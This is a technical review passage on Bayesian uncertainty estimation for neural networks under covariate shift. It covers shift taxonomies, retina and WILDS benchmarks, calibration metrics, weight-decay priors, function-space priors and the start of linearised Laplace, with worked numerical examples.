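# Uncertainty under covariate shift in neural networks: linearised and function-space Bayesian methods

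## Covariate shift and what a network's uncertainty should do

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training fits to examples that pair an input with a label. Given a new input, a classification network returns a probability for each class, and the largest of these is its confidence. The inputs a network receives in use usually differ at least slightly from those it was trained on, for example because a hospital replaces its scanner or a chemist turns to a new family of compounds. Accuracy then often falls without a matching fall in confidence. Covariate shift is a change of this kind in which the correct label for any given input stays the same. "Covariates" is the statistical term for input features.

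Bayesian methods average the predictions of many sets of weights that fit the training data, rather than relying on one set. The averaged prediction should be less certain for inputs where the training data allow those predictions to differ. Nobody can compute this average exactly for a modern network. Linearised methods make the calculation manageable by replacing the trained network with a first-order approximation in its weights. Function-space methods start from assumptions about the network's predictions, for instance that they should be uncertain far from the training data, and use those assumptions when fitting the weights.

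### Two kinds of shift

*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) defines covariate shift as a change in the distribution of inputs $x$ between training and testing, while the distribution of labels $y$ given an input stays the same. Training pairs come from $p_{\text{train}}(x)\,p(y\mid x)$ and test pairs from $p_{\text{test}}(x)\,p(y\mid x)$. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a classifier that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to label cartoons. The correct label for a cartoon cat is still "cat", but its pixels look almost nothing like those in the training set.

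*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten datasets with realistic shifts, includes a non-image example from drug discovery. The input is a molecule's graph of atoms and bonds, and the label records the molecule's results in 128 biochemical assays. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues group the molecules by scaffold, meaning a cluster with similar structure, and keep the test scaffolds out of the training set. A molecule's assay results don't depend on whether it is in the training or test set, so $p(y\mid x)$ stays the same while $p(x)$ changes.

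Semantic shift differs from covariate shift in that the test inputs belong to classes the network was never trained on, so every class it can predict is wrong. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two as separate axes. A bicycle is a semantic shift for a classifier with no bicycle class, while familiar objects at night are a covariate shift. The same paper notes that benchmarks for out-of-distribution detection, the task of flagging unfamiliar inputs, do not specify which of the two they are meant to measure.

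Papers also use the term "semantic shift" differently. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reserves it for novel classes. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) describes it as any change in $P(Y)$, which taken literally would include a change in how common the known classes are. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) gives the usual definition of covariate shift but describes semantic shift in terms of the relation between input and target.

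Even careful papers can confuse covariate shift with semantic shift, where the test inputs belong to new classes. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019), a widely used comparison of methods, distinguishes shifted inputs with a known label from inputs in new classes. But its text experiment trains on ten of twenty newsgroup topics and calls the other ten "shifted". Those ten topics are new classes, so a good score on them is no evidence about performance under covariate shift.

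### The recurring test sets

Most of the evidence on the subject comes from a handful of datasets. MNIST contains handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 small photographs in ten classes, and SVHN photographed house numbers. The retina tests come from *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks* (Band, Rudner and colleagues, 2022). The task is to decide whether a scan shows sight-threatening disease, meaning grade 2 (moderate) or worse on a scale from 0 to 4.

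| Test | Training inputs | Test inputs | Kind of shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated digits | MNIST digits | The same kind of digits, increasingly rotated | Covariate, at moderate angles |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Clean photographs | Photographs with noise, blur and other damage, at five intensities | Covariate |
| CIFAR-10 against SVHN | Photographs in ten classes | House numbers | Semantic |
| Retina, country shift | 35,126 scans from the United States | 2,929 scans from India, with other equipment and patients | Covariate, approximately |
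| Retina, severity shift | 33,545 scans with at most moderate disease | 3,524 scans with severe or proliferative disease | Covariate, with changed class proportions |
| WILDS: Camelyon17 | Lymph-node tissue from three hospitals | Tissue from a different hospital | Covariate, approximately |
| WILDS: OGB-MolPCBA | Molecules on one set of scaffolds | Molecules on other scaffolds | Covariate |
| WILDS: iWildCam | Animal photographs from some camera traps | Photographs from other traps | Covariate, mixed with changed animal frequencies |

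Several of these classifications need a caveat. A 6 rotated by 180 degrees is a 9, so $p(y\mid x)$ does not stay fixed under extreme rotation. SVHN is a semantic shift for a network trained on CIFAR-10, but Izmailov and colleagues also test networks trained on MNIST on it, and for those it is a covariate shift because a printed 4 is still a 4. In the retina data, both countries use the same grading scale, but their graders may apply different thresholds, and Band and colleagues warn that some labels are wrong.

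Class proportions cause a subtler problem, because they can change $p(y\mid x)$ from one camera to another. If a photograph shows only a blurred shape in the dark, the most probable species depends on what lives nearby, whereas the frequency of deer at a site is irrelevant when the photograph clearly shows a deer. Camelyon17 avoids this problem because tumour and normal tissue are balanced in both the 302,436 training patches and the 85,054 patches from the new hospital, according to *Accuracy on the Line* (2021). Prior work cited by Koh and colleagues attributes most of the variation between hospitals to how laboratories stain their slides.

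WILDS groups its datasets by whether the test domains appear in training. In domain generalisation, the test domains (hospitals, cameras, scaffolds) are all new. In subpopulation shift, they also appear in training, and only their proportions change. Neither term implies covariate shift, because the relation between inputs and labels can differ between domains. For example, the task in one WILDS dataset is to predict the star rating of a product review by a reviewer not seen in training, and the same words may earn five stars from one reviewer and four from another.

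### What the uncertainty should do

Under semantic shift, no class is right, so the network should spread its probability over the classes, or the system should abstain. The desirable output is harder to state under covariate shift, because a right answer exists and the network may well find it. Ovadia and colleagues ask that predictive entropy rise as accuracy falls with increasing shift. Entropy is $H=-\sum_c p_c\log p_c$, which is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when every class has an equal share. Ideally, about 80 per cent of the predictions made with 80 per cent confidence would still be right under shift.

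They ask for lower confidence only when the shift reduces accuracy. A network that labels cartoons as accurately as photographs need not be less confident about cartoons. Unfamiliarity alone is therefore a poor reason for uncertainty, which should depend on whether the training data determine the label at the new input.

Two sources of doubt are at work here. Noise uncertainty, which the literature calls aleatoric, comes from the data themselves: a smudged scan may be compatible with either diagnosis however many scans one collects. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited data, and more data could remove it. With a distribution over weights $w$, a standard decomposition separates them:

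$$H\big(\mathbb{E}_w[p(y\mid x,w)]\big)=\mathbb{E}_w\big[H(p(y\mid x,w))\big]+I(y;w).$$

The left side is the entropy of the averaged prediction. The first term on the right is the average entropy of the individual predictions, which represents noise, and the mutual information $I(y;w)$ measures how much those predictions disagree. Suppose two networks both give a scan a 50 per cent chance of disease. The total is 0.693 (using natural logarithms), all of it noise. If one network instead gives 99 per cent and the other 1 per cent, the average and the total are unchanged, but the noise term is only 0.056 and the remaining 0.637 is epistemic. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, caution that the split is a modelling convention, since the same variability can count as noise or as epistemic uncertainty depending on the model and the input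 features. Covariate shift should mainly raise the epistemic part, although a noisier scanner will also raise the noise term.

### From weights to functions

A Bayesian treatment starts with a prior $p(w)$, a distribution over the weights before anyone has looked at the training data $\mathcal D$. Bayes' rule turns it into the posterior:

$$p(w\mid\mathcal D)\;\propto\;p(w)\prod_{n=1}^{N}p(y_n\mid x_n,w).$$

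To predict, one averages over the posterior, and the result is the posterior predictive distribution:

$$p(y\mid x,\mathcal D)=\int p(y\mid x,w)\,p(w\mid\mathcal D)\,dw.$$

Ordinary training skips the average and keeps the MAP estimate, the single set of weights with the highest posterior density. For a Gaussian prior with mean zero and precision $\lambda$ (precision is inverse variance), this is

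$$w_{\text{MAP}}=\arg\min_w\Big\{-\sum_{n}\log p(y_n\mid x_n,w)+\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2\Big\},$$

which is training with a penalty on large weights. One set of weights cannot disagree with itself, so a MAP network has no epistemic term at all.

The integral has no closed form for a neural network, so practitioners approximate the posterior. Variational inference chooses the distribution from a convenient family that is closest to the posterior in KL divergence. A better approximation does not always give better predictions under shift. Izmailov and colleagues found that a very close approximation can predict less accurately than the MAP estimate on corrupted images.

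One can also work with the function a network computes rather than directly with its weights. *Tractable Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Rudner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) treats a network with random weights as a random function, whose values at any finite set of inputs form a random vector. If that vector is jointly Gaussian for every finite set of inputs, the random function is a Gaussian process. A mean function and a covariance function $k(x,x')$ then specify it completely.

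Gaussian processes matter here because regression with them has an exact answer. Take a prior mean of zero and observation noise of variance $\sigma^2$. Let $K$ hold the covariances among the training inputs and $k_*$ those between the training inputs and a new input $x_*$. The posterior at $x_*$ is Gaussian, with

$$\text{mean}=k_*^{\top}(K+\sigma^2I)^{-1}y,\qquad \text{variance}=k(x_*,x_*)-k_*^{\top}(K+\sigma^2I)^{-1}k_*.$$

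With one training point labelled 2, prior variance 1 everywhere and $\sigma^2=0.1$, a new input whose covariance with the training point is 0.9 gets mean 1.64 and variance 0.26. An input with covariance 0 gets mean 0 and variance 1, the same as under the prior. The prior therefore determines the model's predictions far from the data.

### Three methods for comparison

A deep ensemble averages the predicted probabilities of several networks, each trained separately from different random starting weights. Five networks give most of the benefit but require five times as much training as one. Gillis and Trappenberg still use ensembles as the standard for rating other methods.

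Dropout switches off random units of a network during training. Monte Carlo dropout also does so at prediction time and averages the outputs of several passes. This corresponds approximately to variational inference and needs only one trained network.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo draws weights from the posterior by simulating a particle moving over a surface whose height is the negative log posterior density. The distribution of the samples converges to the true posterior as the run gets longer, so the method serves as a reference for methods that need less computation. However, Izmailov and colleagues needed several hours on eight graphics processors even for small networks.

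### Measuring uncertainty

The negative log-likelihood of a prediction is $-\log p(y_n\mid x_n)$, where $y_n$ is the true label. The Brier score is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the truth, divided by the number of classes:

$$\text{BS}=\frac1C\sum_{c=1}^{C}\big(p(c\mid x_n)-\mathbb 1[c=y_n]\big)^2.$$

The negative log-likelihood and the Brier score are both averaged over the test set, and lower is better. Both are proper scoring rules: a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probabilities. The negative log-likelihood penalises confident mistakes much more heavily. In a two-class problem, lowering the probability of the true class from 0.01 to 0.001 adds 2.3 to the negative log-likelihood but less than 0.02 to the Brier score. A few such predictions can therefore dominate the average negative log-likelihood while having little effect on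 the average Brier score.

Expected calibration error (ECE) compares confidence with accuracy directly. One sorts the predictions into bins $B_s$ by confidence and averages the gaps:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_s\frac{|B_s|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_s)-\text{conf}(B_s)\big|.$$

ECE is easy to interpret, but a low ECE does not make a model useful. In the American retina test set, 19.2 per cent of scans are positive, so a model that gave every patient a 19.2 per cent chance of disease would have an ECE of zero and no diagnostic use. ECE also depends on the choice of bins.

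Two further measures depend only on how a model ranks inputs. The first, for detection, scores each input by its uncertainty and computes the area under the ROC curve (AUROC). The curve plots the share of shifted inputs flagged against the share of familiar inputs flagged by mistake, as the threshold varies. The area equals the probability that a random shifted input has higher uncertainty than a random familiar one, with ties counting half, and chance level is 0.5. Band and colleagues also report a separate AUROC for the diagnosis itself. The second measure, selective prediction, refers the most uncertain fraction $\tau$ of cases to an expert and measures performance on the rest. Performance should rise with $\tau$ if the uncertainty estimates are informative.

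A small example shows how much these measures can differ. Suppose a classifier's confidence is always either 0.95 or 0.70, and we run it on 100 images from the training distribution and 100 shifted ones.

| | Confidence 0.95 | Confidence 0.70 | Accuracy overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar images | 80 images, 74 correct | 20 images, 13 correct | 87% |
| Shifted images | 10 images, 6 correct | 90 images, 36 correct | 42% |

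On the familiar images the accuracies in the two bins are 0.925 and 0.65, so the ECE is $0.8\times0.025+0.2\times0.05=0.03$. On the shifted images they are 0.60 and 0.40, and the ECE rises to $0.1\times0.35+0.9\times0.30=0.305$ because confidence falls much less than accuracy. Detection still looks good. In a random pair of one familiar and one shifted image, the shifted image has the lower confidence with probability $0.9\times0.8=0.72$, and the two tie with probability $0.1\times0.8+0.9\times0.2=0.26$. Counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of $0.72+0.13=0.85$. Selective prediction also helps, since referring the 90 least confident of 100 shifted images raises accuracy from 42 per cent on the full set to 60 per cent on the remaining ten.

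Conversely, a network that is equally accurate on both sets, with the same spread of confidences on each, would have a detection AUROC of 0.5 but could still be perfectly calibrated.

Band and colleagues found something close to both patterns in the severity test, in which networks trained on at most moderate disease were tested on severe cases. An ensemble of three networks fitted by a type of variational inference detected the severe scans with an AUROC of 79.7 per cent, the best of twelve methods, but its ECE on them was 0.15. An ensemble using Monte Carlo dropout had an ECE of only 0.03, but its detection AUROC was 38.3 per cent, worse than chance, because it tended to be more certain about severe scans than about ordinary ones. That certainty was mostly warranted, as the dropout ensemble classified 87.4 per cent of the severe scans correctly. The variational ensemble classified only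 54.4 per cent correctly, and because every scan in that set shows sight-threatening disease, it missed the disease in nearly half of them.

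## How a penalty on weights becomes a prior over functions

Each setting of the weights defines a function, so a prior over weights implies a prior over functions. If the model is linear in its weights, simple algebra gives the function-space prior exactly. Deep networks usually have no such formula, and much of what researchers know about their priors comes from sampling random networks or studying infinitely wide ones.

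### From a decay coefficient to a prior

Give each of the $P$ weights an independent Gaussian prior with mean zero and precision $\lambda$. The joint density is a product of $P$ Gaussian densities, and its negative logarithm is

$$-\log p(w)=\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2-\frac P2\log\frac{\lambda}{2\pi}.$$

The last term does not depend on $w$, so it does not affect which weights are best. Adding the first term to the summed loss gives the MAP objective. A different prior gives a different penalty. For example, a Laplace prior penalises the absolute values of the weights instead of their squares (Rudner, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023, *Function-Space Regularization in Neural Networks*).

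Most training code averages the loss over examples instead of summing it, and the coefficient in the code is then not the prior precision. Suppose training minimises

$$\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^N \ell_n(w)+\frac c2\lVert w\rVert^2 .$$

Multiplying the objective by $N$ leaves the minimum unchanged and turns the average loss into a sum, so the prior precision is $\lambda=Nc$. With $c=0.0005$ and 50,000 examples, the precision is 25 and the standard deviation of each weight is $1/\sqrt{25}=0.2$. With the same coefficient and only 500 examples, the precision is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 2. Copying a coefficient from a large dataset to a small one therefore loosens the prior a great deal. If the code omits the factor of one half from the penalty, the precision in the first example is 50.

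The name "weight decay" comes from the form of the update. A step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ on the penalised loss is

$$w\leftarrow w-\eta\,(\nabla L+cw)=(1-\eta c)\,w-\eta\nabla L,$$

where $L$ is the average loss. Each step shrinks the weights by a fraction $\eta c$ and then follows the data. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, point out that the equivalence ties the penalty to the learning rate. If the code specifies the shrinkage per step directly, say 0.00005, the implied $c$ is 0.0005 at a learning rate of 0.1 but 0.001 at a learning rate of 0.05, and the prior precision doubles with it.

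### Why AdamW fits only loosely

Adam, a widely used optimiser, divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size. If the penalty is part of the loss, Adam rescales the penalty's gradient too, so weights with large gradients shrink more slowly. Training can still converge only to stationary points of the penalised loss, so the MAP reading holds in principle. Loshchilov and Hutter's AdamW rescales only the gradient of the data loss and shrinks all weights at the same rate. On image classification, it reduced test error by about 15 per cent relative to Adam with the penalty in the loss.

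After that change, weight decay no longer corresponds to a fixed Gaussian prior. Loshchilov and Hutter prove that no single penalty coefficient reproduces AdamW's steps when the rescaling differs between weights. They also show that if the rescaling factors $s_i$ stayed fixed throughout training, decay would correspond to a penalty proportional to $\sum_i s_i w_i^2$, which is a Gaussian prior with a separate precision for each weight. A weight whose gradients are typically ten times larger would have ten times the prior precision. However, this "prior" would depend on the training data, and in real training the factors change at every step.

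A later analysis treats AdamW's weight decay as a limit on the size of each weight. AdamW's update is $w\leftarrow w-\eta(u+cw)$, where $u$ is the rescaled gradient. When the weights stop changing, $u_i=-cw_i$ for every weight. Since the rescaling keeps $|u_i|$ at about 1 or less, no weight can settle at a size much above $1/c$. *Cautious Weight Decay* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes AdamW as minimising the unpenalised loss inside the box $|w_i|\le 1/c$, though it notes that a proof of convergence is lacking. *Implicit Bias of AdamW* (2024) shows that if AdamW converges, it converges to a point satisfying the first-order conditions of this constrained problem. As a prior, this box gives equal density to every point inside it. With $c=0.1$ the limit is 10, so weights of 0.2 and 5 are equally probable, whereas a weight of 5 lies 25 standard deviations out under the Gaussian prior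 computed above.

Loshchilov and Hutter credit Aitchison with a Bayesian interpretation of decoupled decay. It treats training as tracking the best value of each weight as that value drifts from step to step, and the decay expresses an assumption about the drift. This assumption is not a prior on the final weights either, so multiplying an AdamW coefficient by $N$ does not give a prior precision that a Bayesian method can safely use.

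### Models that are linear in their weights

Let the model be $f(x)=\phi(x)^\top w$, where $\phi(x)$ is a fixed vector of features. Under the Gaussian prior, $f(x)$ is a weighted sum of independent Gaussian variables, and so are its values at any finite set of inputs, jointly. The prior over functions is therefore a Gaussian process with mean zero and covariance

$$k(x,x')=\mathbb E\big[\phi(x)^\top w\,w^\top\phi(x')\big]=\frac{\phi(x)^\top\phi(x')}{\lambda}.$$

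With features $(1,x)$ the functions are straight lines, and with $\lambda=0.5$ their prior covariance is $2(1+xx')$. Although both weights have the same variance, the prior variance of the function rises from 2 at $x=0$ to 20 at $x=3$, because uncertainty in the slope has a larger effect on the function's value further from the origin.

Inference in terms of weights and inference in terms of functions give the same answer here. Suppose the only training point is $x=1$, $y=2$, with noise variance 1. The Gaussian process formulas give a prediction at $x=3$ with mean $8\times2/5=3.2$ and variance $20-8^2/5=7.2$. In terms of weights, the posterior has mean $(0.8,0.8)$ and covariance

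$$\begin{pmatrix}1.2&-0.8\\-0.8&1.2\end{pmatrix},$$

so the prediction at $x=3$ has mean $0.8+3\times0.8=3.2$ and variance $1.2-4.8+10.8=7.2$. At the training input itself the variance falls from 4 to 0.8. Burt, Ober and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Variational Inference in Function-Space*, use models of this kind to test function-space methods, because the exact answer is available and each function corresponds to only one set of weights. The linearised network, too, is linear in its weights: its features are the entries of the Jacobian, and its covariance is the tangent kernel divided by $\lambda$.

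The weight penalty also becomes a penalty on function values. Collect the values of a function at a set of inputs in a vector $h$, and let $K$ hold the prior covariances among those inputs. Of all the weights that produce $h$, the smallest have penalty

$$\min_{w:\,\Phi w=h}\ \frac\lambda2\lVert w\rVert^2=\frac12\,h^\top K^{-1}h,$$

where the rows of $\Phi$ are the feature vectors and a pseudo-inverse replaces $K^{-1}$ if $K$ is singular. For the line $1+x$, both weights are 1 and the weight penalty is $0.25\times2=0.5$. The same line has values 1 and 4 at $x=0$ and $x=3$, and the right-hand side for those two values is also 0.5. Values that no choice of weights can produce, such as three points that do not lie on a line, have an infinite penalty.

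The quantity $h^\top K^{-1}h$ is the squared norm of the function in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, a space of functions whose norm is determined by $k$. Training a linear model with squared error and weight decay therefore favours functions that fit the data and have a small norm. If the penalty matches the assumed noise, the trained function is exactly the mean of the Gaussian process posterior, but ordinary training does not compute the posterior variance.

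The norm depends on how one writes the model. Replacing the features $(1,x)$ by $(1,10x)$ leaves the set of available functions unchanged, since a slope weight one tenth as large gives the same line. But with the same $\lambda$, the prior variance at $x=3$ rises from 20 to 1,802, because steep lines need smaller weights than before.

### The prior of a nonlinear network

For a nonlinear network, the induced prior over functions is the distribution of functions one gets by drawing weights from $p(w)$. Its density at a finite set of inputs $x$ is

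$$p\big(f(x)\big)=\int p(w')\,\delta\big(f(x)-f(x;w')\big)\,dw',$$

where the delta function selects the weights that produce the given values. Sampling from this distribution takes one pass through the network. Evaluating the density is much harder, because the integral collects every set of weights that computes the same outputs. Reordering the hidden units, for instance, changes the weights and leaves the function as it was. A function's prior density consequently depends on how much of weight space produces it as well as on how small its weights are, and the simple equality between penalty and norm no longer holds.

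The prior over functions depends on the architecture as much as on the variance of the weights. *All You Need is a Good Functional Prior for Bayesian Deep Learning* (Tran, Rossi and colleagues, 2020) describes the effect of a weight prior on the function as hard to characterise and control.

### Infinitely wide networks

The integral becomes manageable when the layers are very wide. Take one hidden layer of $n$ units,

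$$f(x)=\frac1{\sqrt n}\sum_{j=1}^n v_j\,a(u_j^\top x),$$

where $a$ is the activation function and the weights $u_j$ and $v_j$ are independent standard Gaussians. The $n$ terms are independent and identically distributed with mean zero, so by the central limit theorem their scaled sum approaches a Gaussian as $n$ grows. The same argument applies jointly to any finite set of inputs. The limit is a Gaussian process with covariance $k(x,x')=\mathbb E_u[a(u^\top x)\,a(u^\top x')]$. Vladimirova, Verbeek and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Priors in Bayesian Neural Networks at the Unit Level*, trace the result to 1996 for one hidden layer and to 2018 for deeper networks.

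With $n$ units and the ReLU activation, which keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero, the output has an excess kurtosis of $15/n$. Excess kurtosis measures how heavy a distribution's tails are, and it is zero for a Gaussian, which is the limit as $n$ grows. The output's excess kurtosis falls from 1.5 with ten units to 0.015 with a thousand.

The infinite-width limit removes feature learning, the adaptation of hidden units to the task that occurs when a network of ordinary width is trained. In the limit, the covariance is an average over random hidden units and does not depend on the labels, so Bayesian inference reduces to regression with a similarity measure fixed in advance. *Posterior Bayesian Neural Networks with Dependent Weights* (2025) adds that if a network has several outputs, they become independent in the limit. A ten-class network then cannot use what it learns about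 cats to help it recognise dogs. Vladimirova, Arbel and Girard (2021), in *Dependence between Bayesian neural network units*, show that units remain dependent at finite width.

Papagiannouli, Trevisan and Zito (2026), in *Beyond NNGP*, recover some feature learning in wide networks by studying rare events. (NNGP is short for the Gaussian process that a wide network approaches.) The probability that a random network's outputs, divided by $\sqrt n$, lie near a given vector $h$ falls roughly as $e^{-nI(h)}$, where $I(h)$ measures how unusual $h$ is. After conditioning on data with squared error, the corresponding quantity is

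$$I_{\text{post}}(h)=\min_K\Big\{\tfrac12\sum_i(h_i-y_i)^2+\tfrac12h^\top K^{-1}h+C(K)\Big\},$$

up to a constant, with the sum running over training points. The first two terms are the familiar data fit and norm. The third is the cost of hidden units whose covariance $K$ differs from the infinite-width one, for which $C$ is zero. A fixed Gaussian process has no minimisation over $K$. Here the best $K$ depends on the labels, and Papagiannouli and colleagues prove that it differs from the infinite-width covariance unless the labels are all zero.

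This result relies on an unusual posterior, in which Papagiannouli and colleagues multiply the log-likelihood by the width $n$, so the data gain weight as the network grows. In one experiment they fitted a ReLU network with a single hidden layer of 128 units to six points on a step function, at inputs from −3 to 2, and sampled its predictions at $x=5$, outside the training range. The reweighted posterior had mean 1.936 and standard deviation 0.187, compared with 1.879 and 1.977 under the ordinary weighting. Treating a fixed Gaussian process in the same way would divide its standard deviation by $\sqrt{128}\approx11.3$, which gives 0.175, so nearly all of the narrowing comes from the reweighting. The step function equals 1 at $x=5$, so the reweighted posterior mean is about five standard deviations from the true value.

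In the same one-dimensional example, the predictions of the two theories, one with adapted and one with fixed covariances, agreed in some regions but diverged as the test input moved away from the training data. This matters for covariate shift because the infinite-width Gaussian process may approximate a finite network less well at the inputs where an uncertainty estimate is most needed, though the evidence is a single small problem.

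### The most probable weights and the most probable function

Consider the model $f(x)=e^t x$ with a standard normal prior on its one weight $t$, and suppose there are no data yet. The most probable weight is $t=0$, which gives slope 1. The slope $s=e^t$ has its own density, however:

$$p(s)=\frac{1}{s\sqrt{2\pi}}\exp\!\Big(-\tfrac12(\log s)^2\Big).$$

Setting the derivative of $\log p(s)$ to zero gives $\log s=-1$, so the most probable slope is $e^{-1}\approx0.37$. This is lower than the slope of 1 at $t=0$ because the exponential compresses the lower end of the scale. An interval of width 0.1 around $t=0$ covers a range of about 0.1 in slope, but the same interval around $t=-1$ covers only 0.037. The second interval has less probability, but that probability is spread over a much narrower range of slopes, so the density is higher at slope 0.37 (0.66) than at slope 1 (0.40).

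Qiu, Rudner and colleagues (2023) give an extreme example in *Should We Learn Most Likely Functions or Parameters?*. Rewriting a model in terms of $w'=(w-w_0)^3$, element by element, does not change the functions it can compute or their probabilities. But the density of $w'$ is infinite at $w'=0$, so the MAP estimate becomes $w_0$ whatever the data. The network that ordinary training seeks therefore depends partly on how the weights are parameterised.

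In 1993 Wolpert, in *Bayesian Backpropagation Over I-O Functions Rather Than Weights*, derived the correction needed to find the most probable function instead. Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the network's outputs, at a chosen set of evaluation inputs, with respect to its weights. If there are at least as many output values as weights and the mapping is locally one-to-one, the prior density of the function is

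$$p(f)\ \propto\ p(w)\,\det(J^\top J)^{-1/2}.$$

The training loss gains the term $\tfrac12\log\det(J^\top J)$. In the slope example with one evaluation input at $x=1$, $J=e^t$, so the term equals $t$. Minimising $t^2/2+t$ gives $t=-1$, as before. For a model linear in its weights, $J$ is constant, so the correction has no effect.

The determinant is small when large changes to the weights barely alter the function, so the correction favours functions whose weights don't need to be precise. Wolpert noted that these include functions computed by networks with redundant hidden units, and took this as an argument for pruning and weight sharing.

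The matrix $J^\top J$ has a row and a column for every weight. For one of the networks that Loshchilov and Hutter trained, which has 11.6 million weights, the matrix would have about $1.3\times10^{14}$ entries and take up over 500 terabytes at four bytes each. With ten outputs, its determinant would be zero unless there were at least 1.16 million evaluation inputs. The determinant also changes with the weights, so training would have to recompute it at every step. Rudner and colleagues cite this computational burden as the motivation for function-space empirical Bayes, a penalty on predictions that requires less computation.

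### The case for and against the most probable function

Qiu and colleagues give arguments for and against optimising the function rather than the weights. In favour, predictions depend only on the function, and the corrected objective gives the same answer however the weights are parameterised. They replaced Wolpert's finite set of evaluation inputs with a distribution of inputs and tested the method on an artificial regression problem with a known prior and noise level. The method had lower test error than ordinary MAP training across a wide range of sample sizes. Its training error also stayed near the true noise level of 0.1, whereas ordinary MAP training fitted the noise when the sample was small.

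Those gains depended on the choice of evaluation inputs and on the assumed noise level. When the evaluation inputs covered only the interval from −0.1 to 0.1 and the test inputs ranged from −1 to 1, the method performed worse. This matters under covariate shift because the method needs some idea in advance of where the test inputs will lie. When the assumed noise was ten times too large, the correction outweighed the data and the model underfitted, while the ordinary estimate remained relatively stable.

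The problem is worse in neural networks, where the prior density can be infinite. If two hidden units have the same incoming weights and the same outgoing weights, slightly raising one unit's incoming weight and lowering the other's matching weight by the same amount leaves the output unchanged to first order. The determinant is then zero and the prior density infinite, so a network with duplicated units is optimal however badly it fits. Adding a small constant to the diagonal of the matrix removes the infinity. Qiu and colleagues also approximate the regularised determinant by a penalty on how much the outputs change under small random perturbations of the weights, which requires only forward passes.

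This approximation, called L-MAP, had lower error than ordinary MAP training on seven of eight small regression datasets. When a large image network pretrained on other photographs was adapted to CIFAR-10, L-MAP reached 96.4 per cent accuracy against 96.3 for MAP, with an expected calibration error of 2.1 per cent against 2.6. On other image tasks the differences were small and calibration did not always improve. The CIFAR-10 comparison used ordinary test photographs, so it does not show how L-MAP performs on shifted data. Qiu and colleagues conclude that the distinction matters less in practice without a well-motivated prior, and they question whether dependence on the parametrisation is a serious fault when the parametrisation stays fixed during training.

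The most probable function also depends on arbitrary choices, because its density depends on how one measures distance between functions. In the method of Qiu and colleagues, the choice of evaluation inputs determines this distance. In the slope example, measuring slopes by their ratios instead of their differences would move the most probable slope from 0.37 back to 1.

A Bayesian average avoids the dispute because it is the same whether one integrates over weights or over functions. In the example, the average slope is $e^{1/2}\approx1.65$, which is closer to the slope from the most probable weight than to the most probable slope. Qiu and colleagues likewise found, in a regression with two adjustable bumps, that the most probable function approximated the average better only when the prior on the weights was wide. Wolpert had already pointed out that one cannot absorb the correction into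 a redefined prior, because the new prior would change the average. The induced prior therefore matters more for uncertainty under shift than the choice between the two modes, neither of which represents epistemic uncertainty.

### What independent Gaussian weights favour as depth grows

Tran and colleagues drew functions from networks with tanh activations and standard normal weights. With two layers the samples varied with the input, but as depth increased to four and eight layers they flattened towards horizontal lines. The covariance of infinitely wide ReLU networks shows a related effect. If two inputs of equal length have correlation $\rho$ at one layer and the network has no bias terms, their correlation at the next is

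$$\rho'=\frac1\pi\Big(\sqrt{1-\rho^2}+\rho\,(\pi-\arccos\rho)\Big).$$

Two perpendicular inputs have a correlation of 0 before the first hidden layer. Their correlation rises to 0.32 after one hidden layer, 0.49 after two, 0.68 after four and 0.83 after eight. Under the prior, deeper networks therefore tend to give more similar outputs for different inputs.

A prior that favours flat functions gives poor uncertainty estimates under covariate shift. In the extreme case, every function drawn from the prior is constant. If the prior variance is 1, a single observation with noise variance 0.1 then reduces the variance to 0.09 at every input, however far it is from the observation.

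ReLU networks of finite width have a different problem, which is that their units have heavier tails in deeper layers. Vladimirova, Verbeek and colleagues proved that under independent Gaussian weights the probability that a unit in layer $\ell$ exceeds $u$ in size falls roughly as $\exp(-u^{2/\ell})$. The tails are Gaussian in the first layer and exponential in the second, and in the fourth they fall only as $\exp(-\sqrt u)$. At $u=9$, ignoring constants, these expressions are below $10^{-35}$, about $10^{-4}$ and 0.05. The theorem does not apply to tanh networks, whose units are bounded. It is consistent with the Gaussian limit because the heavy tails carry less probability as the network gets wider. But a deep network of moderate width will sometimes produce extreme outputs under this prior, and in a classifier these mean near-certain predictions before the network has seen any data.

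Tran and colleagues write that a fixed Gaussian prior on the weights can be a problem, especially in deeper networks, but is not always one. *Posterior Bayesian Neural Networks with Dependent Weights* also objects to the assumption that weights are independent, because the weights of trained networks show dependence and heavy tails. *Posterior and variational inference for deep neural networks with heavy-tailed weights* (2024) favours heavy-tailed priors on the weights, partly because they appear to need less tuning than Gaussian ones. Tran and colleagues instead adjust the weight prior until the random functions it produces resemble draws from a hand-chosen Gaussian process.

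## Linearising a trained network to obtain predictive variance

Linearised Laplace gives a trained network the epistemic uncertainty that a MAP estimate lacks. It keeps the network's output as the mean prediction and computes the variance from a linear approximation of the network around its trained weights, so it needs no retraining.

### From trained weights to an output variance

The first step is ordinary training with a weight penalty, which gives the MAP weights $w^*$. Near those weights, the first-order Taylor expansion of the network is

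$$f_{\text{lin}}(x,w)=f(x,w^*)+J(x)(w-w^*),$$

where the Jacobian $J(x)$ has a row for each output and a column for each weight. This linearised network is still nonlinear in $x$, because $f(x,w^*)$ and $J(x)$ both come from the original network.

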